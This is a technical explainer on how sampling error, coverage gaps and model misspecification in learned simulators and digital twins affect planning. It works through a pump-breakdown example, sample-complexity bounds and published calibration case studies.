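# Model misspecification and small-sample error in learned simulators used for planning

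## What a learned simulator is and how a planner uses it

A learned simulator is a computer model, fitted to records of how a system has behaved, that predicts what the system will do next under each action someone might take. A planner is a procedure that chooses actions by trying them in such a model and comparing the predicted results. Robotics groups use the two together to move arms and push objects. Plant operators, fisheries managers and health ministries use versions of them to test a machine setting, a catch limit or a school closure before putting it into effect. Testing actions in the model takes some computing time but avoids the expense of real failures, such as a wrecked robot. However, the model can be wrong for two different reasons. It may have been fitted to too little data, which more data would fix, or it may have a form that could not match the system with any amount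 of data.

### States, actions, rewards and value

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions in sequence. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, formulates the problem as a Markov decision process. The state s is everything about the system that affects what happens next, and the action a is what the controller does in that state. The transition model P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′, given the current state and action. The reward R(s, a) is a number that scores the step. "Markov" means that, given the present state and action, earlier history doesn't help predict what happens next. One can always make this true by including enough history in the state, but the state then becomes much larger.

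For example, an operator can run a pump slow or fast each day. Running it slow earns 2 and never breaks the pump. Running it fast earns 3, but a breakdown costs 20. The probability that fast running breaks the pump is 0.02 on a cool day and 0.18 on a hot day. Half of all days are hot, and what happens on one day does not affect the next. The state is the day's temperature, there are two actions, and the only unknowns in the transition model are the two breakdown probabilities.

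| What the operator knows | Risk at fast speed | Fast earns, on average | Slow earns | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The day is cool | 0.02 | 2.6 | 2 | fast |
| The day is hot | 0.18 | −0.6 | 2 | slow |
| Nothing about the temperature | 0.10 | 1 | 2 | slow |

A fast day earns 3 − 20p on average, where p is the breakdown risk. This equals the 2 earned on a slow day when p is 0.05, so the operator should run fast only when the risk is lower than that. Without a thermometer, the operator has only the average risk of 0.10 to go on, and does best by running slow every day and earning 2. With a thermometer, the operator can run fast only on cool days and earn 2.3 on average.

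"Fast when cool, slow when hot" is a policy, a rule that says which action to take in each state. Ranking policies for the pump is easy because no day affects the next. Most systems are less obliging: hard running today wears the bearings that tomorrow's output depends on, and a policy then needs a score that looks ahead. That score is its value, the expected total of all rewards from now on, with later rewards discounted:

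V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, which is enough to make a planner prefer the shorter route. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the task ends at each step. The task then lasts about 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) call the effective horizon in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. At γ = 0.95 it is 20 steps, or two seconds for a controller that acts every tenth of a second. At γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, so the simulator has to be accurate much further into the future.

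A policy's value depends on the transition model, so the same policy can have one value in the simulator and another in reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows this dependence by writing the transition model as a subscript on the value. Planners rank policies by their value in the simulator, but people care about their value in reality. When the two rankings disagree, a planner may prefer a policy that does better in the simulator but worse in reality. This preference is called model exploitation.

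### Collect, fit, plan, act, observe

Work with a learned simulator is iterative and starts with collecting data. Some policy runs the real system, perhaps a random one or a human operator's habits, and a log records each state, action, reward and next state.

When states and actions are few enough to list in a table, fitting the model means counting transitions. The estimated probability of reaching s′ after taking a in s is the number of times that happened divided by the number of times a was taken in s. If the pump broke on 5 of 40 fast days, the fitted risk is 0.125. Luo and colleagues note that these estimates converge to the true probabilities as the samples grow without limit. If an action has never been tried in a given state, the formula divides zero by zero, so the designer has to choose the entry. The version that Luo and colleagues give assigns equal probability to every possible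 next state. R-MAX, an algorithm from 2002, instead assigns the highest possible reward to any state-action pair with too few trials, which leads the planner to try those pairs and collect the missing data.

When there are too many states to list, a neural network replaces the table. Training adjusts the network until its predicted next states are close to the recorded ones, on average over the states and actions in the log. A low average error therefore does not guarantee accurate predictions for states and actions that the log does not contain.

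The planner then searches the fitted model for good actions, the controller carries them out on the real system, and the results go into the log for the next fit. Murphy gives a practical reason for repeating this cycle. A planner that works from a single fixed batch of data may query the model at states where the batch has no data, get unreliable predictions and settle on the wrong behaviour. Acting on the plan produces data from the states it leads to, which is where the model needs to be good. Many projects can't afford to repeat the cycle, or can't do it safely, and stop after one round.

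### World models and digital twins

A world model is a learned simulator in the form of a neural network trained on observations such as images. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a small one, with 15 million parameters, that trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. Its encoder turns each video frame into a short list of numbers called an embedding. Its predictor takes the current embedding and an action and returns the next embedding, so the network never has to generate the next image. The model learns from a fixed set of recordings without rewards. The recorded behaviour need not be good, but Maes and colleagues do require the recordings to cover the system's dynamics well enough. They tested the model on simulated tasks such as pushing a block into a target position and moving a cube with a robot arm.

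A digital twin is a computer model of one particular real system, updated with data from that system. An early NASA definition describes a simulation of a single vehicle as built, which uses the best physical models, the vehicle's sensor readings and the history of its fleet to mirror the life of the real vehicle in flight. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins*, find twins today in manufacturing, healthcare and transport. They use the US National Academies' definition, which requires data to flow both ways, so that readings from the system update the model and predictions from the model drive decisions about the system. Engineers call it a digital shadow if data flow automatically only from the system to the model, and a digital model if people transfer the data by hand.

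Many systems called digital twins do not meet that standard. Chen and colleagues cite a review in which fewer than 10% of digital-twin studies demonstrated any feedback from the model to the physical system. A digital twin also need not be entirely learned; it may combine equations from physics with parts fitted to data, and the equations determine in advance much of what the model can represent.

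### How planners search a model

For a model small enough to write as a table, the classical method is dynamic programming. It rests on the observation that the best value of a state equals the best immediate reward plus discounted value of what follows:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Value iteration starts from any guess at V, computes the right-hand side for every state, takes the results as the new V and repeats. Each pass multiplies the largest error in V by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 about 44 passes bring it below 1% of its starting value. The result is a policy that covers every state and is optimal for the model. However, the table of values can become too large to compute. If a state consists of ten gauge readings with ten levels each, the table needs ten billion rows.

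Larger models call for sampling. The planner gives up on a rule for every state and looks only for a good sequence of actions from the present one. The crudest version draws many random sequences, runs each through the model and picks the best. The cross-entropy method improves on this by learning where to draw:

1. Sample a batch of action sequences from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution.
2. Run every sequence through the model and score the predicted result.
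3. Keep the best few, known as the elites.
4. Refit the distribution to the elites, so that its centre moves towards them and its spread usually narrows, and go back to the sampling.

After enough rounds, the distribution narrows to a small group of similar plans that score well. In LeWorldModel, the score is the distance between the predicted final embedding and the embedding of a picture of the goal. The cross-entropy method needs only scores, not derivatives of the model. According to *Manufacturing Differential Sparsity* (2026), practitioners often prefer it to gradient-based search because it does better on navigation and on manipulation with a lot of contact. The method also keeps the plans that score best in the model, even when a good score comes from an error in the model's predictions.

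Planners of this kind seldom carry out the whole sequence. They execute the first action or the first few, observe the resulting state and plan again from there. This is called replanning, or model predictive control in control engineering. Maes and colleagues replan because prediction errors accumulate as the model runs on its own output, and a new observation resets the starting point.

Searching over fixed sequences of actions can lose reward even when the model is perfect, and this loss is easy to mistake for a fault in the model. Murphy gives an example with two steps and a choice of up or down at each. Going down first leads to a certain reward of 20. Going up first leads with equal probability to one of two states. In each state, one move gives a reward of 30 and the other gives nothing, but the move that gives 30 differs between the states. Any fixed sequence that starts with up averages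 15, so the planner goes down and gets 20. A policy that observes the state before choosing its second move would go up and get 30 every time. The loss occurs because the search ignores what the controller will be able to observe later. Replanning after the first move can't recover it, because the planner has already gone down.

The remaining approach is to train a policy inside the model. The simulator generates imaginary experience, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm uses it to improve the policy. Dyna, from 1990, mixed this imaginary experience with real experience. Dreamer 4, a recent system that Murphy describes, trained its world model on 2,500 hours of video of people playing Minecraft, along with their keyboard and mouse actions. Its policy first learned to imitate the players, then improved using only imaginary experience. A trained policy responds immediately, whereas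 searching at every step is slow. Search is better when goals change, because it can use the same model with a new reward without retraining.

### Planning as if the model were true

In their plain form, all these methods compute the best plan for the fitted model as if it were the true one. This is called certainty equivalence. It is the natural reading of the recipe "learn the decision process, then compute the policy", and it ignores how good the fit is. Suppose an operator without a thermometer has a fitted breakdown risk of 0.04. Whether that estimate comes from one breakdown in 25 fast days or a hundred in 2,500, the certainty-equivalent plan is to run fast, because 0.04 is below the break-even risk.

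A planner could in principle instead keep a probability distribution over the unknown quantities, update it by Bayes' rule after each observation and choose actions using the whole distribution. For a single day at the pump this changes little, because the expected earnings depend only on the distribution's average. Over many days it helps more, because the planner can calculate whether a few fast days now would provide information worth having. Murphy describes exact planning with hidden quantities as intractable in general, which largely explains why certainty equivalence remains the default.

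### Four ways for a prediction to miss

When the pump breaks on a day that the simulator rated as low risk, there are several possible causes, with different remedies.

Inherent randomness is uncertainty that no model can remove. If the true probability of a breakdown is 0.18 when the pump runs fast on a hot day, even a perfect simulator can't predict which hot days will end in one. Sampling error is the gap between the fitted model and the one that unlimited data from the same source would give. For example, a lucky run of fast days can put the fitted risk below 0.05. This error shrinks as the log grows. Misspecification means that no model in the chosen class, the set of models that the fitting procedure can return, matches the real system. A pump model that leaves out temperature gives hot and cool days the same risk, however long the log is. A coverage gap is a state or action that the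 data-collecting policy never tried. If the operator has always run the pump slowly on hot days, another ten years of the same habit will add no data about running it fast in the heat.

Murphy remarks that misspecification is nearly always present, because the world is bigger than any model that fits in a machine. Sampling error is nearly always present too, because logs are finite. A working simulator therefore usually has both kinds of error, mixed together in the same numbers.

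## Sampling error: what too little data does to a transition model

Suppose the model class contains the true system. Any error is then sampling error, which a long enough log would remove. This holds for the pump operator without a thermometer, because a model with a single breakdown probability can match the average risk of 0.10 exactly.

### Estimating a risk by counting

With k breakdowns in n fast days, the fitted risk is k/n. Over many repetitions of the experiment this estimate is right on average, but any one log can miss. If the true risk is p, each day's outcome has variance p(1 − p). The variances of independent days add up, so the count k has variance np(1 − p), and dividing the count by n divides its variance by n². The typical error of the fitted risk (its standard deviation) is therefore

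√( p(1 − p) / n )

Halving the error takes four times as many fast days, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

The harm from sampling error depends on how close the true risk is to the break-even point of 0.05, where the best decision changes. At a true risk of 0.10 the operator should run slow, but a certainty-equivalent planner runs fast whenever the fitted risk falls below 0.05.

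| Fast days in the log | Typical error of the fitted risk | Breakdown counts that lead to fast running | Chance of such a log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.095 | 0 | 35% |
| 40 | 0.047 | 0 or 1 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0 to 4 | 2.4% |

The wrong choice lowers earnings by 1 a day on average. Each fast day in the experiment also earns 1 less than a slow one, so going from 10 fast days to 100 lowers earnings by 90 during the experiment. It also reduces the expected loss afterwards from about 0.35 a day to about 0.02. If the operator then keeps to one plan, this reduction makes up for the 90 in about 280 days.

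Wrongly running slow also lasts longer as a mistake than wrongly running fast. An operator who wrongly runs fast keeps adding fast days to the log, and the breakdowns soon correct the estimate. Suppose instead that an operator with a thermometer has tried fast running on ten cool days, when the true risk is 0.02 and fast is the better choice. There is an 18% chance that the pump broke at least once, which puts the fitted risk at 0.10 or more. A certainty-equivalent planner then runs slow on cool days, so the log gains no more fast cool days that could correct the estimate.

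### Distributions over many next states

A pump has two outcomes, but most transition models spread probability over many next states. A common measure of the error is the L1 error, the sum over all next states of the absolute difference between the fitted and the true probability. For a state-action pair with S possible next states and n visits,

P(L1 error ≥ ε) ≤ (2^S − 2) · exp(−nε²/2)

The proof uses the fact that the L1 error is twice the largest amount by which the fitted model overestimates the probability of any set of next states. There are 2^S − 2 such sets, excluding the empty and full sets. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that an average of independent draws strays far from its expected value, the chance of overestimating any one set's probability by at least ε/2 is at most exp(−nε²/2). Summing over the sets gives the bound.

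With S = 10 and 95% confidence, the bound gives about 2,000 visits per state-action pair for an L1 error of 0.1, and about 50,000 for an error of 0.02. If the simulator has 10 states and 2 actions, the operator needs about 2,600 visits to each of the 20 pairs to be 95% sure that all of them are within 0.1 at once.

These are worst-case figures. For the pump, where S = 2, the bound gives about 740 fast days to keep the fitted risk within 0.05 of the truth, but about 140 are enough if the true risk is 0.10. The bound is higher partly because it also covers a pump that breaks on half of all days, for which counting is least precise, and partly because the proof is loose. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution* (2018) tightens bounds of this kind by using another measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as an intermediate step. *On the Convergence of the Empirical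 Distribution* (2012) gives a different bound, exp(−(n/2)(ε − √(S/n))²), which holds once ε exceeds √(S/n). This bound is weaker for 10 next states but stronger for 1,000, where it lowers the number of visits needed for an L1 error of 0.1 from about 139,000 to about 116,000. Under either bound, when there are many next states, the data needed grow roughly in proportion to their number.

### Rare events

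If the pump has not broken in n fast days, the fitted risk is 0. The formula for the typical error then also gives 0, even though the log may contain very little information about the risk. It is safer to calculate the range of risks that could plausibly have produced a log with no breakdowns. A pump with risk p survives n fast days with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 3/n. Forty days without a breakdown are therefore compatible with a risk of about 0.075, at which the pump should run slow. It takes 59 such days to bring the upper limit below 0.05.

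The accuracy of a rare event's estimated probability depends on how many times the event has happened rather than how many days the log covers. If the event has a small daily probability p and the log covers n days, the typical error as a share of p is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of events. Estimating p to within 10% therefore takes about a hundred events, or 100,000 days of data if the event happens on one day in a thousand.

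Suppose that fast running also starts a fire on one day in a thousand, and that a fire costs 2,000. Fires then cost 2 a day on average, which is more than the 0.6 that fast running gains on a cool day. A log of 300 fast days has a 74% chance of containing no fire. In that case, counting gives fires a probability of zero, so they never occur in simulated runs. By the 3/n rule, the fire risk could still be as high as 0.01 a day, and the average cost as high as 20 a day. The operator would have to learn about the fire risk some other way, such as from the records of other pumps of the same make.

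### Biased values from unbiased counts

Even if every fitted probability is right on average, the values computed from them may not be. Take a pump that earns 1 a day until it breaks for good, again with a daily risk of 0.10, and set γ to 0.95. If q is the chance of surviving a day, the value satisfies V = 1 + γqV, so

V = 1 / (1 − γq)

which is 6.9 at q = 0.9. This curve bends upwards, so an overestimate of q raises V by more than an equal underestimate lowers it.

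Suppose the operator estimates q from ten test days, installing a new pump after each breakdown. If there are no breakdowns, which happens 35% of the time, the pump never breaks down in the fitted model and its estimated value is 20. With one breakdown the estimated value is 6.9, and with two it is 4.2. Averaged over all possible logs, the estimated value is 10.7, even though the estimate of q averages exactly 0.10. With 40 test days the average value falls to about 7.7, and with 100 to about 7.2.

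The direction of the bias depends on the rewards. If the reward were −1 for each day a broken pump waited for repair, the same arithmetic would overstate the loss and make the estimated value too low. The bias shrinks faster than the random error, roughly as 1/n rather than 1/√n. After 100 days in this example, the bias is about 0.3, while a single estimate typically misses by about 1.5, so the bias matters mainly for very short logs.

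Mannor and colleagues analyzed the general case in 2007, as *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) recounts. Starting from a Bayesian estimate of the transition probabilities, they derived second-order approximations to the bias and variance of a fixed policy's estimated value, which an analyst can use to put a confidence interval around the estimate. This bias is present even when there is only one policy to evaluate. A planner that picks the policy with the highest estimated value adds a further upward bias.

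### How much data near-optimal planning needs

The pump that breaks for good also shows why a long horizon makes sampling error expensive, since a small error in q affects every future day. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, write the error in the value of a fixed policy as

V̂ − V = γ (I − γP̂)⁻¹ (P̂ − P) V

where P is the table of true transition probabilities under the policy, P̂ is the fitted table and I is the identity matrix. The product (P̂ − P)V is the error, in each state, of predicting the value one step ahead. The inverse matrix adds up these one-step errors along the future that the fitted model predicts, and each of its rows sums to 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon.

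With rewards between 0 and 1, no value exceeds the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). The one-step error is therefore at most about 1/((1 − γ)√n), and adding it up over the future multiplies it by the effective horizon again. By this reasoning, a value error of ε requires about 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) visits per state, ignoring logarithms. This is too high by one factor of the effective horizon, because the value one step ahead cannot be highly variable at every step. The step-by-step variances, suitably discounted, add up to the variance of the total reward, which has a fixed ceiling.

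Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, used this fact to reduce the fourth power to a cube. To estimate the optimal value of every action to within ε, with failure probability δ, they showed that it is enough to draw a total number of samples of the order of

S · A · log(SA/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. They also stated a lower bound of the same form, which would mean that no method could manage with substantially fewer. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, found gaps in the proof of that lower bound as it appeared in the 2013 journal paper. They supplied a new proof, which covers the task of finding a near-optimal policy when the number of samples for each state-action pair is set in advance. The cube itself doesn't depend on this repair. A 2020 result by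 Feng and colleagues, which Zurek and Chen list, has the same power of the horizon and also holds when the sampler adapts to what it has seen, though its logarithm contains only δ.

The source of the cube is easiest to see in the hard cases that Zurek and Chen build for their proof. The system earns 1 per step until it falls into a dead state that earns nothing, and the actions differ only slightly in their chance of survival. Suppose γ = 0.99 and two actions have per-step survival chances of 0.99 and 0.9905. Their values are about 50.3 and 51.5. The planner has to distinguish a failure rate of 0.0100 from one of 0.0095, and it takes about 40,000 trials just to make the typical error as small as that difference. At γ = 0.95, with a survival chance of 0.95 for the worse action and the same gap in value, about 370 trials are enough. The horizon is five times longer in the first case, and the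 planner needs over a hundred times as much data.

By the formula, a fivefold increase in the horizon multiplies the data requirement by 125 if ε stays the same. However, values also grow with the horizon. If the tolerated error is a fixed percentage of the largest possible value, such as 5%, ε grows in proportion and the requirement rises only fivefold. Which comparison is right depends on whether absolute or percentage losses matter.

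The formula also can't be used to estimate how many samples a particular project needs, because the upper and lower bounds match only up to constant factors, and the constants in Zurek and Chen's two theorems differ by a factor of about a hundred million when both are stated for the same accuracy. The bounds do show how the number of samples needed scales, and that certainty equivalence is within a constant factor of the best possible method in the worst case. Certainty equivalence is therefore not inherently wasteful of data, provided that the model class is right and the data cover every state and action.

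Planning well can require much less data than learning an accurate model. For a fixed horizon and accuracy, the total number of samples needed to evaluate a policy grows roughly in proportion to the number of states, S, while the transition table has about S² entries. Chen, Chi and colleagues conclude that value estimates can be reliable even with far too little data for a faithful model. This is possible because the value calculation uses only one weighted average from each row of the table, and errors in the individual entries largely cancel in that average. The L1 bound is stricter because a small L1 error makes every such average accurate, whatever weights a later task puts on the next states.

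When data are scarce, planning with a shorter horizon than the task's own can give better results. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) restates a 2015 bound by Jiang and colleagues that splits the loss into two parts. The first comes from ignoring distant rewards and shrinks as the planning horizon grows. The second comes from sampling error, grows with the square of the planning horizon and falls as 1/√m, where m is the number of samples per state and action. *POMRL* also tests m = 5, 10, 20 and 50 in a random example with 10 states and 2 actions. With more samples, the loss fell and the best planning horizon became longer.

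### Actions that the log does not contain

These sample-size results assume access to a generative model, which can be sampled any number of times at any state and action. An operator with a fixed log has only the state-action pairs recorded during the system's past operation.

The result can be a coverage gap, as with the operator who always runs the pump slow on hot days. A thousand fast days in cool weather are enough to estimate the cool-day risk to within about 0.004, but they provide no data on running fast in the heat. Rare exceptions to the habit help little. If the operator runs fast on one hot day in a hundred, and half of all days are hot, collecting a hundred fast hot days takes about 55 years. The total length of a log is therefore a poor guide to its quality. A better measure is the number of visits to the states and actions that a proposed plan would use.

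In systems with continuous states the gap is harder to spot, because the log may contain many different actions and still not be enough to determine their effects. For example, a system's next state might be ax + bu plus noise, where x is the present state and u is the control input. If the controller always set u to −0.5x, we can learn from the log only that the state shrinks to 0.4 of its size at each step. A model with a = 0.9 and b = 1 fits this perfectly, and so does one with a = 1.4 and b = 2. But with the controller off, the first model predicts that the state shrinks by 10% a step, and the second predicts that it grows by 40%.

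Control engineers therefore vary the inputs on purpose while they collect data, which they call exciting the system. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) sets out how much data is then needed to fit a linear system. Data collection must first last for a burn-in time, the minimum needed to excite every part of the system's behaviour. Before that, the equations for the fit may have no unique solution. The burn-in time depends on the confidence wanted but not on the accuracy. After it, the number of observations needed grows as 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error in the coefficients, which is the same square-root law as for counting breakdowns.

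Neural world models have the same problem. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed this in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, using a simulated system whose hidden state was a pair of numbers that followed a linear rule with noise. The network's only input from the state was a nonlinear distortion of it. They used four distortions, with five training runs for each, and every run had 100,000 recorded transitions. They varied how far the state determined the action, from σ = 0, where the action was a fixed function of the state, to σ = 1, where it was purely random, with four settings in between. The overall spread of the actions was the same at every setting, so a summary of the actions alone would not have revealed the difference.

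At σ = 0, the networks accurately predicted the results of the recorded kind of action but made large errors on other actions. They could not separate the effect of the action from the system's own motion, as in the two-coefficient example. As σ rose, the errors on other actions and in both estimated effects fell. Zhang and colleagues then had a planner choose among 210 six-step action sequences to bring the state as close as possible to a goal. The planner's final distance from the goal, averaged over 180 goals that some sequence could reach exactly, fell sharply as σ increased and came close to zero when the actions varied most. Since every run had the same number of transitions, the improvement came from the variety of the data rather than their amount.

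They also proved that a model with a small average error δ on the recorded kind of action can have an error of δ/σ² on a standard set of more varied actions, which is 25 times as large when σ = 0.2. They constructed this case to show what can happen, and a particular trained network may do better. The proof assumes linear dynamics with Gaussian noise and a distortion that loses no information, so the factor may not carry over to camera images of a real robot. The underlying problem should carry over, because it arises whenever the recorded actions follow closely from the state. To cover the dynamics of the system, as Maes and colleagues require, recordings need to include different actions taken in similar states.

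Low variation in the actions and a small sample also make each other worse. In an ordinary linear fit, the typical error in the estimated effect of an action is proportional to 1/(σ√n), where σ is the standard deviation of the actions around the operator's habit and n is the number of transitions. Reaching the same precision takes 25 times as many transitions at σ = 0.2 as at σ = 1, and at σ = 0 no number is enough. Testing on held-out parts of the same log will not reveal this problem, since the held-out actions follow the same habit. The operator has to try some different actions where that is safe.

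## Misspecification: the error that more data does not remove

Longer logs and more varied actions lead to the right transition model only if the model class contains it. For a pump model with a single breakdown probability, the class is every number between 0 and 1. For a neural network, it is every function the network can produce with some setting of its weights. If the real system lies outside the class, fitting usually still converges to one member as the data grow.

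### The model that fitting converges to

Most fitting procedures use maximum likelihood, which means choosing the model that gives the recorded data the highest probability. Let g be the true distribution of the data and f the distribution that a candidate model predicts. As the log grows, the average log probability per record under f approaches its expected value under g, which splits into two parts:

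E[log f] = E[log g] − KL(g ‖ f), where KL(g ‖ f) = E[log(g/f)]

The first part is the same for every candidate. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if f equals g and positive otherwise. Maximizing the likelihood is therefore the same as minimizing the divergence. The Stanford lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) give this derivation and add that convergence requires a single best candidate and some technical conditions. That candidate is the best-in-class model. Statisticians call its parameters "pseudo-true", and *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes them as the actual target of fitting when the class is wrong.

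The records in a simulator's log depend on one another, so the theory for independent draws does not fully apply. In a review of a monograph by the econometrician Halbert White, Shalizi explains that White's treatment extends to dependent data, though some kinds of misspecification prevent even convergence to the best approximation. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves a similar result for Bayesian updating, in which the updated probabilities concentrate near the candidates with the smallest divergence. If several candidates tie, beliefs may settle on a group of them and never on a single one, a case that *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2025) allows for.

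For a transition model, the quantity that fitting minimizes is an average over the log:

Σ d(s, a) · KL( P(· | s, a) ‖ P̂(· | s, a) )

Here d(s, a) is the share of records with state s and action a, P is the true transition model, and P̂ is the candidate model. The shares depend on the policy that collected the data, so changing that policy can change which model is best in class. If the model predicts the next state with Gaussian noise of fixed spread, the divergence is proportional to the squared distance between the true and predicted averages. Fitting then minimizes the average squared error, as is common when training neural networks.

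The logarithm also makes the fit sensitive to bad records. With Gaussian noise, a faulty reading ten standard deviations from the prediction counts about as much as a hundred ordinary readings. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) warns that when data are contaminated, the nearest model in this sense may not be a desirable one.

### The pump with a missing variable

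Suppose the pump operator has a thermometer but uses a model with only one breakdown probability. If a share h of the fast days in the log were hot, the best risk estimate this class of model can give is the average over those days, 0.02(1 − h) + 0.18h. The operator uses the model in a climate where half of all days are hot.

| Model | Hot share of logged fast days | Fitted risk | Plan | Earnings the model predicts | Actual earnings |
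|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One risk | 50% | 0.10 | slow every day | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| One risk | 10% | 0.036 | fast every day | 2.28 | 1.0 |
| A risk for each temperature | either | 0.02 and 0.18 | fast when cool | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The log with 10% hot days could come from a trial in spring, or from a careful operator who seldom ran the pump fast in the heat. After 10,000 fast days from either source, the fitted risk would typically be within 0.002 of 0.036, and the plan would still be to run fast every day. The plan changes only if the hot share of the log rises above about 19%, where the average risk passes the break-even point of 0.05. Even then the operator earns 2.0, because a model with one risk for all days cannot produce a plan to run fast only on cool days.

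The same one-number model is correct for an operator without a thermometer, as long as the future mix of days matches the mix in the log. Whether a model is misspecified therefore depends partly on the predictions needed from it.

### How a model class comes to be wrong

A model can be misspecified because it lacks a variable or because its equations have the wrong form, such as a straight line for a curved relationship. In feedback control, leaving a fast vibration out of the equations can make the system unstable as well as less efficient.

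A related problem is hidden state, where the current observation lacks relevant information that earlier observations would help to supply. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, Shao and colleagues, 2024) describes a small test of this. An agent walks ten steps along a corridor to a prize, and each step gives a reward of −1. The agent wins only if it arrives when a status light reaches full brightness, and the light's next setting depends on its last two settings. Two other lamps come on when the agent wins.

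Talvitie and colleagues hand-coded the exact best-fitting model among those that use only the current observation, so the model had no sampling error. For the moment of arrival, it predicted a brightness of one third for each lamp, an average that never occurs in the real task. The planner's value table treated any brightness below one half as off, so the agent never won in simulation and the planner never learned to walk to the prize. Shortening the simulation to a single step hardly helped. A standard model-free learning method found a good policy, and a planner with a perfect model found one faster.

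Drift means the system changes while the log accumulates. Suppose wear steadily raises the pump's cool-day risk from 0.02 to 0.06. A model that assumes this risk is constant estimates it at about 0.04 from the whole log, so the plan is to run the pump fast, even though today's risk is above the break-even point. Adding older records makes the estimate worse.

Finally, a neural network can be too small. *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (Abbas, Sokota et al., 2020) tested models of different sizes in Acrobot, a simulated gymnast swinging on a high bar. The agent used short simulated runs to improve its value estimates. It could learn faster than the same method without a model when its model had 64 or 128 hidden units, but planning badly damaged learning when the model had only 16 or 4. Acrobot has no randomness and the agent kept collecting data during training,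 so neither noise nor a permanent shortage of data explains the failure.

### False confidence

Statistical intervals usually shrink as data accumulate, even around a wrong value. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, show this with a simple machine that turns effort x into work y. The model is y = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency before any losses and has a true value of 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction and follows y = 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x), so a line with slope 0.65 is nearly right at low effort but too high at high effort.

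In *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, O’Hagan (2015) lists the estimates from fitting the straight line over three ranges of effort. The figure after ± is the calculated spread of each estimate.

| Observations | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
| 31 | 0.656 ± 0.038 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.529 ± 0.011 |
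| 91 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

With 91 observations at high effort, the estimate differs from the true efficiency by about 17 times its stated spread. The interval fairly describes the uncertainty in the best-in-class slope, which is a different quantity from the efficiency. One estimate, 0.656, is nearly right because its sampling error happened to cancel the misspecification error. With more data from the same range, the estimate moved away from the truth.

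O'Hagan's other example shows that extending the measurements can improve one of a wrong model's estimates while making another worse. An object heats up in a warm medium and then cools, and the model describes the cooling with the wrong curve. When the model is fitted to measurements up to time 1, it predicts that the temperature will peak at time 5.0, but the real peak comes at 2.24. Extending the measurements to time 4 brings the predicted peak to 2.52, but raises the estimated initial heating rate from 10.6 to 12.8, when the true rate is 10.

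Lei, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) give a realistic example in *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model*. They used one published model of human heart muscle cells as the "real" cell and fitted eight parameters of another to its simulated recordings at one beat per second. The fit was excellent, and so were the predictions for two beats per second, a test often used to validate such models. They then simulated a drug that blocks 75% of one of the currents that reset the cell after a beat. The drug made the beat moderately longer in the "real" cell, but the fitted model predicted that the cell would never reset. Two hundred predictions, drawn to represent the remaining uncertainty in the parameters, were all wrong in the same way and too close together to distinguish by eye.

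When Lei and colleagues fitted the correct equations to the same recordings, which contained no drug, they recovered the parameters and predicted the drug's effect accurately. The lack of drug data therefore does not explain the failure by itself. A correct model class can give accurate predictions for conditions outside the log, where a wrong one may make confident errors.

### Adding a term for the model's own error

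Model discrepancy is the difference between reality and the model's output at its true parameter values. Analysts can include it in the fit by writing

observation = model(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

where δ is an unknown function that they estimate together with θ. For the simple machine, O'Hagan describes the effect of a flexible δ. The interval for the efficiency becomes much wider and no longer tightens around the wrong value as data accumulate, though it still misses 0.65. Predictions at an effort of 1.5, within the range of the data, become accurate and improve with more data. At an effort of 6, when all the data lie below 4, more data don't help.

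The data determine only the sum of the two functions, so for any value of the efficiency, some δ makes up the difference exactly. The analyst therefore has to supply outside knowledge about δ, for example that friction losses are zero at zero effort and grow with effort. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only with realistic assumptions of this kind. In a second experiment, on a single ion channel, Lei and colleagues tried several forms of the error term and found that the choice could change the fitted parameters substantially.

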